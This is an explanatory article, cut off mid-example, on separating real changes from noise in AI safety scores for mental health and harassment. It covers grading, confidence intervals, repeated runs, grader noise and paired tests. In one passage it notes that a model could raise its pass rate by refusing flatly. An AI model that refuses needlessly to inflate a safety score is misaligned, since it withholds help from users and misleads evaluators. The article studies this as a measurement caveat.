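# Telling real change from noise in AI safety scores on mental health and harassment

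## What a safety score on mental health or harassment measures

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, test them for harmful answers before release and publish some of the results. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models. Many of the scores in a system card run from 0 to 1 and give the share of test conversations in which the model's answer stayed within the company's rules. Readers comparing one release with the next may find that the harassment score rose by three percentage points, or that the mental health score fell by six. Whether such a difference reflects a change in the model depends on how the score was produced and how much it would have moved even if the model had stayed the same.

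### From a conversation to a number

OpenAI's main test set for these categories is the Production Benchmarks. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) introduced it as a set of multilingual, multi-turn conversations modelled on production data (real user traffic). Each score starts with someone choosing one of these conversations. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds that the conversations are typically very long and that their earlier turns contain bad behaviour from past models. For example, a user might have spent forty messages explaining that the neighbours broadcast his thoughts, while an older model agreed with him.

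The model under test reads all of this and writes the next reply, the only part that is scored. A second language model, the grader, judges whether the reply breaks the relevant OpenAI policy. The reply scores 1 if the grader finds no breach and 0 if it finds one. The published figure is the average, so if 411 of 500 replies pass, the table shows 0.822.

OpenAI calls this metric not_unsafe. A reply passes if it is not disallowed, and it does not have to be kind, useful or clinically sound. A flat refusal would presumably pass most of the time, so a model could raise its score by becoming less helpful. OpenAI tracks needless refusals separately, for instance in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In that card, OpenAI also renamed the metric "safe completion rate" and described it as covering the model's actions as well as its words.

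The grader can also misapply the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) traces a low score on hate (0.868, against 0.943 for the previous model) to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. OpenAI's policies allow such translations, but the grader counted them as failures. A reader who saw only the table would have thought the model had gotten worse.

OpenAI runs these tests on the model without the additional safeguards used in the product. For the August 2026 update of its ChatGPT models, described in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort available, because most usage happens at that setting. A score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting with a particular grader, though the column heading gives only the model's name.

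### What the two categories cover

OpenAI added the mental health category in October 2025, alongside an update to ChatGPT's default model. The category is narrower than its name suggests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the test checks for disallowed content in situations where there are signs that the user may be experiencing isolated delusions (fixed false beliefs), psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (an abnormally elevated, driven state). Self-harm and emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT, have their own rows in the same table. A model's mental health score could therefore improve even if the model got worse with suicidal users.

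Harassment is less clearly defined. The same addendum explains mental health and emotional reliance in a sentence each, but harassment appears only as a row label, so the reader has to rely on the ordinary meaning of the word and OpenAI's wider policies. Going by the ordinary meaning, the person at risk is usually someone other than the user, as when a user asks the model to write a message that will frighten a former partner. The label has also changed. It was "harassment/threatening" in the tables of July and October 2025 and "harassment" from November. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI merged the category into "hate" because the two overlapped.

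### Why the conversations are hard

Before the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI relied on its Standard evaluation, a set of more straightforward requests for disallowed content. By mid-2025 its models scored close to the maximum. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks, scored 1.000 on six of the eight Standard rows that OpenAI published in July 2025, and 0.996 and 0.988 on the other two. OpenAI calls this saturation. eWeek, a technology news site, quoted the company's explanation that older methods become "ineffective at showing meaningful differences". Stanford AIMS Lab also marks *SimpleSafetyTests* as saturated. That public set has 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence, and the lab's entry for it covers 81 models.

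Conversations that every model handles safely add nothing to a comparison between models, no matter how many the test contains. In the July 2025 card, OpenAI judged ChatGPT agent to be on par with o3, an earlier reasoning model, on the Standard set. On the harassment/threatening category of the Production Benchmarks, the same two models scored 0.803 and 0.672, a 13-point gap that the Standard set was too easy to show.

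Scores on a hard test don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI says in nearly every system card that it built the conversations around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, it described them as closer to a "worst case". GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on the hard harassment set, which means it failed about 18% of those conversations, not that it harasses people 18% of the time. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies in ordinary traffic would be flagged under the harassment policy, a rate some three hundred times lower than its failure rate on the hard set.

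If conversations are added to a test because an older model failed them, the test targets that model's weak points and not those of a newer model, which can make the newer model look better by comparison. When OpenAI introduced the mental health test, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.273 and the October version scored 0.926. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and OpenAI had worked specifically on this behaviour, so the natural reading is that the model improved a lot. But some of the gap probably comes from building the test around the older model's failures.

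A score depends heavily on how hard the test is, so 80% is neither good nor bad in itself. Readers can hope to use the difference between two models on the same test, but they need some statistics to interpret it.

### One score as an estimate

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may give two different replies to the same conversation, one that breaks the policy and one that does not. Its behaviour on a given conversation is therefore best described as a probability, such as a nine in ten chance of answering safely. A single graded reply is like one toss of a weighted coin.

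A test score is a proportion, the number of safe replies divided by the number of replies. Behind it stands a quantity that nobody observes, the model's true rate: the share of safe replies it would give across every conversation that OpenAI could have collected by the same method. Call the true rate $p$ and the number of conversations $n$, with one reply to each. A single reply scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent replies divides the variance by $n$, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true rate:

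$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Since nobody knows $p$, the tester puts the observed score in its place. A 95% interval then runs from roughly two standard errors below the score to two above (1.96, to be exact). The 95% belongs to the method: if one repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh conversations, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. For a score of 80%:

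| Conversations | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 points | 74.5% to 85.5% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.5% to 82.5% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many conversations, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$. The error also depends on the score and is largest at 50%. At 99% with 500 conversations it is only 0.4 points, although the simple interval becomes unreliable that close to 100%.

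OpenAI does not print the number of conversations beside its Production Benchmarks scores, but the rounded decimals suggest which line of the table applies. In the GPT-5.6 card, all seven scores on gore (0.800, 0.877, 0.831, 0.800, 0.708, 0.600 and 0.585) are whole numbers divided by 65 and rounded to three places, so the set probably held 65 conversations. At that size, an 80% score has a standard error of 5 points. The four harassment scores in the GPT-5.5 card fit no common denominator below 343, so that set probably held at least a few hundred conversations. These sizes are guesses, and they assume that every model answered the same number of conversations and that each answer counted equally.

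The formula accounts for chance both in which replies the model wrote and in which conversations were in the set. Some published intervals account for only one of these. For its tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI computed 95% intervals with a bootstrap, a method that redraws at random from the existing results thousands of times and measures how much the average varies. OpenAI redrew the model's attempts at each problem and kept the problems fixed. The company noted that this captures the model's randomness on the same problems but not the variation between problems, so the intervals can be too narrow when there are few problems.

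### What "statistically significant" means

Two models with the same true rate will still get different scores, because each score has its own error. A significance test calculates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur if the true rates were equal. Researchers conventionally call the gap statistically significant if that would happen less often than some threshold, usually 5%, but they can choose a different one. OpenAI used 10% when it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on simulated ordinary traffic. A higher threshold catches more real changes but also raises more false alarms.

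The probability that two models really differ depends partly on how likely a difference was before the test, so a significant result at the 5% level does not mean a 95% chance that they differ. Testing many categories also makes a false positive more likely. The October 2025 table had 13 categories. If nothing had changed between two models and the categories were independent, there would be about a 49% chance that at least one category crossed the 5% line.

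A statistically significant change in a safety score is not necessarily an important one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-main, the fast model in that release, did significantly worse than its predecessor GPT-4o on the sexual/exploitative category, but that OpenAI's researchers read the offending replies and found them to be of low severity. The statistics showed that the drop was unlikely to be chance, but the researchers had to read the replies to find out whether it mattered.

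The opposite mistake, dismissing a change as noise because it isn't statistically significant, is the most common. In the same card, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main had also dropped on harassment/threatening, and wrote that this was "not statistically significant and can be attributed to natural noise". But the lack of significance doesn't justify attributing the drop to noise, because either noise or a real decline could have produced it. With a small test set, a real drop of several points will often fail to reach significance. It would have been safer to write that OpenAI could not tell whether the drop was real.

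### 79% against 82%

In April 2026 OpenAI published harassment scores of 0.790 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.822 for its successor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI claimed only that the two models perform on par, though the higher score could be read as a small improvement in avoiding harassment. It has attached a warning to these tables since at least March 2026, when the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described its evaluations as "subject to some variation".

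GPT-5.5 could have scored three points higher than the older model without any real improvement. Replies are partly random, so it may have scored higher by chance. The test may have used so few conversations that a different selection from the same traffic would have put the older model ahead. Or the test may have changed between the two measurements.

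## Measuring run-to-run noise on one unchanged model

A tester can measure how much chance alone changes a score by running one model through the same conversations twice. If the model scores 0.790 the first time and 0.822 the second, a three-point gap between two different models is weak evidence that either is better. This kind of test is called a null comparison because the model is unchanged, so the true difference is zero. It measures the variation that OpenAI warns about in its system cards.

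### Running the same test K times

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Freeze the model. Use a dated snapshot, because a company can put a different model behind the same product name overnight.
2. Freeze the prompts, including every earlier turn of each conversation and any standing instructions that come before it.
3. Freeze the settings, such as the reasoning effort, the limit on answer length and the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks its words).
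4. Freeze the grader: its version, its instructions and its own settings.
5. Run the model through the whole prompt set K times, with a new answer to every prompt each time, and save all the answers and verdicts.
6. For each prompt, record the share of its K answers that the grader judged unsafe.
7. Compute the score of each run, and then the spread of the K scores.

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one run's score and the average of all the runs. If $S_k$ is the score of run $k$ and $\bar S$ is the average, then

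$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(S_k-\bar S)^2}$$

Keeping everything the same between runs is hard. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and had to leave two models out of their pooled results. Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode had a different limit on answer length in each half of the test. OpenAI's o4-mini had the same problem and also doesn't let users set the temperature. They also warn that a provider might return stored answers to repeated requests, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

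With only a few runs, $s$ is unreliable. If five runs give a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the 95% interval for the true value goes from about 1.0 to 4.6 points. The prompt-by-prompt record from step 6 gives a much better estimate from the same runs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) simulated five runs through 100 prompts, with every answer a fair coin toss, and estimated the noise both ways. The estimate from the five run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual prompts, because it used only five numbers instead of the variation in answers to each of the 100 prompts.

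With two runs, the prompt-level noise can be estimated by counting the prompts whose verdict changed. Suppose 20 of 200 verdicts changed between runs. If the model is the same, each of those 20 was as likely to go from safe to unsafe as from unsafe to safe, so the net change behaves like the sum of 20 coin tosses, each worth plus or minus one prompt. The typical net change is the square root of 20, which is about 4.5 prompts, or 2.2 percentage points.

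This shortcut assumes that answers to different prompts vary independently. That would be wrong if something shifted a whole run at once, such as the provider changing its serving software between Monday and Tuesday. The K scores would then spread out more than the changed verdicts predict, so it's worth computing both the actual and the predicted spread. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, found little sign of such shifts when they ran reasoning tasks 30 times per configuration. Differences between whole runs explained only about 1% of the variance in their results. About a quarter of the variance remained after they accounted for the task, the system, the question and the amount of text generated, and that quarter would include ordinary answer-by-answer randomness.

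### Separating the grader's noise from the model's

Both the model and the grader can behave differently on a second run. In *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the industry consortium MLCommons attributes the uncertainty in its safety grades to the choice of prompts, errors by the evaluator models and variation in a system's answers to the same prompt. The spread across K full runs combines the variation in answers with the grader's inconsistency, and two further experiments can separate them.

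To measure grader noise, take the saved answers from one run and have the grader judge them again, perhaps ten times. The answers are identical each time, so any movement in the score comes from the grader. To measure answer noise, generate new answers and keep the same grader with the same instructions. The new scores still contain some grader noise, because a grader with fixed instructions can still change its verdicts, so the tester has to subtract it. Variances add, which gives

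$$\sigma^2_{\text{run}} = \sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{grader}}$$

Suppose that full runs on 200 prompts have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and that ten of the answers are borderline, meaning the grader passes each of them half the time. Regrading the same answers then has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from variation in the model's answers, which is most of the noise in this case.

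In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges. They showed each judge 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts, on topics that included self-harm and toxicity, and asked it to pick the safer answer or call a tie. They then repeated the test with the judges at temperature zero, a setting that many people expect to give identical results. Eight of the 11 judges changed 1.6% of their votes or fewer, and one of those changed none. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7%, Llama 3 70B changed 4.2% and GPT-4o changed 3.1%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that the GPT-4 models are also among the most widely used judges.

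The overall win rate, the share of pairs in which one model's answers beat another's, changed by at most 0.6 percentage points for any judge. But a judge that seems steady on thousands of items can still add noticeable noise to a small category. GPT-4 Turbo changed about 131 of its 2,303 votes. If votes flip in either direction at random, the typical net change is about the square root of the number of flips. Here that is about 11 votes, or 0.5%, which matches the change in win rate that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured. If the same judge changed 5.7% of its verdicts on 200 prompts, the typical net change would be about 1.7 points.

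These judges date from 2023 and 2024 and compared pairs of answers, whereas OpenAI's grader passes or fails single replies. Newer work suggests that the problem persists. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade the same conversation transcripts more than once, and about 4% of the cases it had rated critical or high in severity changed to low or pass.

Grader noise and answer noise need different remedies. Regrading is fairly cheap, and taking the majority verdict of several gradings reduces grader noise without new answers. Reducing answer noise requires more answers. Grader noise is purely measurement error, but answer noise is part of what the test is meant to measure. If a model gives an unsafe answer to some conversation half the time, half the people in that situation would get an unsafe answer. Regrading will not reveal mistakes that the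 grader makes every time, such as failing translations that the policy allows.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

One way to try to remove run-to-run noise is to turn off the randomness in the model's output. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so in principle the same prompt should always give the same answer.

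In practice, an unchanged model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when it always picks the most probable token, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that change can reverse their order. The model then writes a different word, and everything after it can differ too, because each token depends on the ones before it.

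The order of addition changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware groups its sums. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main cause in September 2025. On his blog, software developer Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that nearly all model services give varying results because their load, and therefore their batch size, varies. The earlier explanation was that the variation came from rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes that account as incomplete. The calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch a request lands in. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the "random" choices, doesn't help with this because the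 seed affects only how the model samples from the probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

Engineers can fix the problem, but the fix slows the server down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines could accept the slowdown, but an outside tester who reaches a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have that choice.

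Temperature zero does reduce the noise in some settings. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, at four temperatures and with five random seeds at each. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
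|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Between 5% and 12% of the labels changed even at temperature zero. Larsen found that at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 at that setting came from judge noise alone. The figures also count changes from refusal to partial compliance, which a pass/fail metric like not_unsafe might not register, so they probably overstate how often a pass would turn into a fail.

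Potatmitis and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 on reasoning tasks. Scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more. My guess is that length is the reason.

  

Larsen's models only had to refuse or comply, while the reasoning systems made many model calls in a row, so one changed token had more chances to alter the result.

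Temperature zero also changes what the test measures. Suppose a model answers a conversation safely 60% of the time at its normal setting. At temperature zero it might answer safely every time, and the score would miss the 40% of answers that are unsafe at the setting users get. Wang notes that of the common ways to reduce this noise, only averaging over repeated answers and fixing the seed leave the expected score unchanged. But fixing the seed reproduces one random draw exactly, which hides the noise without removing it from the score. It is safer to test at the setting users get and measure the noise there.

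### Splitting the variance between and within prompts

Some prompts always get a safe answer, some never do, and some go either way. Only the last kind makes a score move from run to run. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers prompt $i$ safely. One answer to that prompt has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is zero if $p_i$ is 0 or 1 and largest if it is one half. The within-prompt variance, $W$, is the average of these values over all the prompts:

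$$W = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)$$

If the prompts stay fixed and their answers vary independently, the run-to-run noise in the score from a single run over $n$ prompts has variance $W/n$.

The prompts also differ from one another. Let $p$ be the average of the $p_i$. The between-prompt variance, $B$, measures how widely they scatter around that average:

$$B = \text{average of } p_i^2 - p^2$$

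Since $W$ equals $p$ minus the average of $p_i^2$, adding the two makes the middle term cancel:

$$B + W = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is the variance in the ordinary standard error for a proportion, which is why that formula covers both run-to-run noise and prompt-sampling noise. Averaging K runs divides only the within-prompt part by K, so for a claim about new prompts of the same kind,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{n}}$$

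In a set of 200 prompts, a model might always answer 140 safely, always answer 20 unsafely, and answer the other 40 unsafely half the time. Its expected score is $(140 + 20) / 200 = 80\%$. The 40 uncertain prompts each have a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none, so $W = 40 \times 0.25 / 200 = 0.05$. The total variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so $B = 0.16 - 0.05 = 0.11$.

On these same 200 prompts, the score from one run has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05/200}$, or 1.6 points. The gap between two runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so 95% of such gaps are within about 4.4 points. Comparing this model with itself would quite often show a three-point "improvement". Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation from 1.6 points to 0.5.

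For a claim about new prompts, the standard error is 2.8 points with one run and 2.4 with ten, and it would still be 2.3 with unlimited runs. The remaining error comes from testing these 200 conversations rather than another 200 that the tester could equally well have collected.

Repeated runs show how a model does on these prompts, but they do little to show how it would do on other prompts like these. A model that always gave the same answers would have no run-to-run noise, but its score on 200 prompts could still be several points away from its true rate across all similar prompts.

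Only repeated runs can show how noisy a test is, because the same 80% score can come with no noise or a lot of it. If the model answered 160 prompts safely every time and 40 unsafely every time, it would score exactly 80% on every run. If every prompt had an 80% chance of a safe answer, the score would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points across runs. Many real prompt sets may be less noisy than the example, because its 20% share of uncertain prompts is towards the upper end of what Larsen saw at temperature 1.0, and prompts that fail exactly half the time are the noisiest possible.

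The noise also depends on the subject of the request. Larsen found the most instability in requests for copyrighted text and the least in requests about self-harm, where no prompt fell below his stability threshold. That result covers only 15 self-harm prompts, which he identified by keyword. They were short and openly harmful, unlike the long conversations in OpenAI's tests, so mental health scores may not be as steady.

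### What researchers have measured

Zhou and colleagues measured this split on their programming problems, which are graded by automatic tests. They define a ceiling, $1 + W/B$, as the largest factor by which repeats can reduce the variance of a score meant to apply to new problems. In the worked example it is $1 + 0.05/0.11$, or about 1.45. Across the models in their pooled results, the median was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. Even endless repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the noisiest. Repeats help so little because the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little run-to-run noise to average out.

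They also describe an easy mistake, which is to use the total number of answers in the formula for the standard error. In the worked example, ten runs of 200 prompts produce 2,000 answers, and using 2,000 gives a standard error of 0.9 points. The correct figure is 0.5 points for the same prompts and 2.4 points for new ones. In their own data, pooling answers this way made intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as they should have been for the fixed set. With correct intervals, they could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard.

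Wang splits the variance the same way, but calls the part between prompts data variance and the part within them prediction variance. Prediction variance was usually the larger part in Wang's results, unlike in Zhou's, because Wang measured the difference between two models on the same questions. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so most of the between-question variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but the randomness in each model's answers doesn't. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the standard error from the answers. Repeats therefore help much more in a paired comparison, the subject of the next section, than for a single score.

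Temperature also affects where the variation comes from. On a test of code reasoning, Wang found that variation between questions was larger than variation in answers at temperature 0.2 but smaller at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, so their low ceiling may not hold at higher settings. Both studies also used tests with correct answers. Wang says it is not yet known how well the findings carry over to other kinds of tests, and a safety test adds a grader that can be noisy.

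Wang also warns against using the spread between runs as the only error bar, and cites Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, as an example of this. Neither that spread nor OpenAI's bootstrap intervals account for the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

A null comparison can also mislead if the question is about retraining. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their random training seed. If the seed made no real difference, about 5% of the pairs should have differed significantly at the 5% level. On one test more of them did, and on another fewer did. Two models trained in the same way can therefore differ by more than sampling noise would explain. Repeated runs on one snapshot don't measure this variation, because the snapshot was trained only once.

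### How quickly do scores settle?

Gautam and colleagues built SimpleAudit to compare models for uses that have no established safety test, such as public services in Norwegian. One model plays the user in a multi-turn conversation, and another gives the result a grade from 0 to 4, which the tool converts to a scale of 0 to 100. They put models through eight Norwegian scenarios ten times each. To see how many runs were enough, they repeatedly drew random subsets of the ten runs and measured how far each subset's average was from the average of all ten. For the safety-trained models, the typical distance per scenario fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. They concluded that ten runs were enough to make scores stable to within about one point.

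Much of that fall seems to come from the method. If nine runs are picked from a group of ten without picking any twice, the only thing that can vary is which run gets left out. Let $\bar x$ be the average of all ten runs and $x_j$ the score of the run left out. Then

$$\frac{10\bar x - x_j}{9} - \bar x = \frac{\bar x - x_j}{9}$$

The nine-run average is always one-ninth as far from the ten-run average as the omitted run is. Here the omitted run is 8.3 away, and one-ninth of that is 0.92, which matches the published 0.9. If all ten runs were included, the distance would be zero however noisy the model was.

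Gautam and colleagues probably, though not certainly, drew the runs without replacement. They call their method a bootstrap, which usually means that the same run can be picked more than once, but that would have given about 2.8 points at nine runs. They also applied the method to Petri, an Anthropic tool for finding worrying behaviour in models. Petri's "concerning" score fell from 0.38 to 0.04, which also fits the one-ninth pattern, but its "input hallucination" score doesn't fit, as it fell from 1.47 to 0.38.

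The 8.3-point figure slightly understates single-run noise because each run is part of the average it is compared with. Correcting for this gives about 8.7 points. Averaging nine new runs divides this noise by three, so their average would typically be about 2.9 points from the model's long-run average. For ten runs, the distance would be about 2.8 points.

Their conclusion may still be roughly right for the overall score. The 2.8 points applies to a single scenario, and averaging over eight scenarios would reduce it to about one point if their noise is independent and similar in size. But the conclusion would not hold everywhere. When they tested other models on a larger set of 36 scenarios, single runs of the whole set had standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 points for two sizes of the Norwegian model Borealis. Averages of ten runs would then have standard errors of 1.4 and 1.6 points. The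 larger model scored 1.4 points higher, but that difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so it can't be distinguished from noise.

### Choosing K

The right number of runs depends on what the tester wants to know. For the set of 200 prompts in the worked example, the figures in points are:

| Runs per model (K) | Standard deviation of the average, same prompts | 95% range for a gap between two K-run averages of one model, same prompts | Standard error for new prompts |
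|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

If a company uses the same prompts for every release, it would need about five runs of each model to tell whether a two-point drop is more than run-to-run noise. For a one-point drop it would need about 20, because halving the noise takes four times as many runs. These are the fewest runs that would make an observed drop of each size stand out from noise. Reliably detecting a real drop of the same size would take more.

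The tester doesn't know the noise in advance, so it makes sense to start with a pilot. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs, which is enough to estimate both parts of the variance from the prompt-level results. With $\hat p_i$ as the share of safe answers to prompt $i$ in K runs, the estimate of the within-prompt part is

$$\hat W = \frac{K}{K-1} \times \text{average of } \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$$

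The factor in front corrects for the way answers to a prompt look steadier than they are when there are only a few of them. The between-prompt part is the variance of the $\hat p_i$ minus $\hat W/K$. A tester who has only the overall score of each run needs many more runs. Potatmitis and colleagues calculated that they needed at least nine runs to judge whether noise made a five-point difference unreliable, and they used 30.

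Some testers want to classify individual prompts, for instance to find the conversations in which a model sometimes fails. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, where three answers matched the verdict from all the samples only about 95% of the time. Occasional failures are easy to miss. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt one time in ten, five runs will all be safe 59% of the time.

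If the goal is a claim about new prompts, it is usually better to spend the money on more prompts. With a budget of 2,000 answers, ten runs of 200 prompts give a standard error of 2.4 points, while one run of 2,000 prompts gives 0.9. But good prompts can be expensive, especially if clinicians have to write or check them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs when a new prompt costs $c_p$ and a new answer costs $c_g$:

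$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\times\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

In the worked example, if a new prompt costs 20 times as much as one graded answer, three runs is the best choice. Any number from two to six would give a standard error within 3% of the lowest possible for the same money.

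## Testing whether two models differ

A company that has scored an old model A and a new model B needs to know whether the gap between the scores is more than noise. If the individual results are available, comparing the models prompt by prompt gives a much more precise answer than the common shortcut of checking whether the 95% intervals around the two scores overlap. People often conclude from an overlap that the models are equally good, and they are often wrong.

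### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Suppose model A answers 80% of 500 prompts safely, and model B answers 85% of 500 other prompts safely. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from 76.5% to 83.5% for A and from 81.9% to 88.1% for B. But a significance test gives a p-value of 0.037, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

The two intervals overlap unless the gap is larger than $1.96 \times (\text{SE}_A + \text{SE}_B)$. Adding the standard errors assumes the worst case, in which one score is too high whenever the other is too low. Independent errors often partly cancel, so the standard error of the gap is smaller than the sum. If both scores have the same standard error, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, but the intervals don't separate until the gap reaches 3.9. Waiting for them to separate is then like testing at the 0.6% level, which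 misses many real differences.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap works in one direction. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, an article about household health surveys, explains that if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the p-value is below 5%, but that the p-value can also be below 5% when they do overlap. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the overlap rule among false interpretations of confidence intervals, so the mistake isn't unique to AI.

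### Two standard errors for the same gap

If the two models answered different prompts, the errors in their scores are independent and their variances add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

This is also the formula for a reader who has only two published scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests by a researcher at Anthropic, notes that it throws away information when both models answered the same prompts. In that case the tester can subtract one result from the other on every prompt. Let $D_i$ be B's score on prompt $i$ minus A's. With one pass/fail answer per model, $D_i$ is 1 if only B was safe, −1 if only A was safe and 0 if they got the same verdict. The standard error of the average difference is

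$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the } D_i}{n}}$$

The same quantity can be written in terms of the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' results across the prompts:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

If the models pass and fail exactly the same prompts, $\rho$ is 1. If A's result on a prompt doesn't help predict B's, $\rho$ is 0 and the two formulas give the same result. Wang compares this to exam results. If one student gets 50% on this year's exam and another gets 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. That can't explain the gap if both students took the same exam.

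When the two scores have similar standard errors, the paired one is about $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the unpaired one:

| Correlation | Paired standard error, as a share of unpaired | Prompts needed, as a share of unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 10% |

On existing tests the correlation is often around 0.5. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports 40 comparisons between open models on four public tests. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, with the middle half of the comparisons between 1.60 and 2.75. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired.) Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that on many tests the paired standard error of the gap is about the same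 as the standard error of one model's score, which is what a correlation of 0.5 would give.

Pairing helps little when the answers are very random. Two models' answers are correlated only because some prompts are harder than others for both models, while run-to-run noise is independent between the models. In the previous section's example of a model that scores 80%, differences between prompts made up 0.11 of the total variance of 0.16. With one answer per prompt, even two identical copies of that model would have a correlation of 0.11/0.16, or about 0.69. If every prompt had the same 80% chance of a safe answer, the correlation would be zero and pairing would not help.

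Pairing also helps less when the models fail on different prompts, as might happen if retraining fixed one kind of failure and introduced another. Kotawala found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Pairing is still worth doing, because it takes no extra work and increases the standard error only if the correlation is negative.

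### A worked example with 200 prompts

Suppose A and B each answer the same 200 harassment prompts once. A is safe on 158 of them (79%) and B on 164 (82%):

| | B safe | B unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 150 | 8 | 158 |
| **A unsafe** | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| **Total** | 164 | 36 | 200 |

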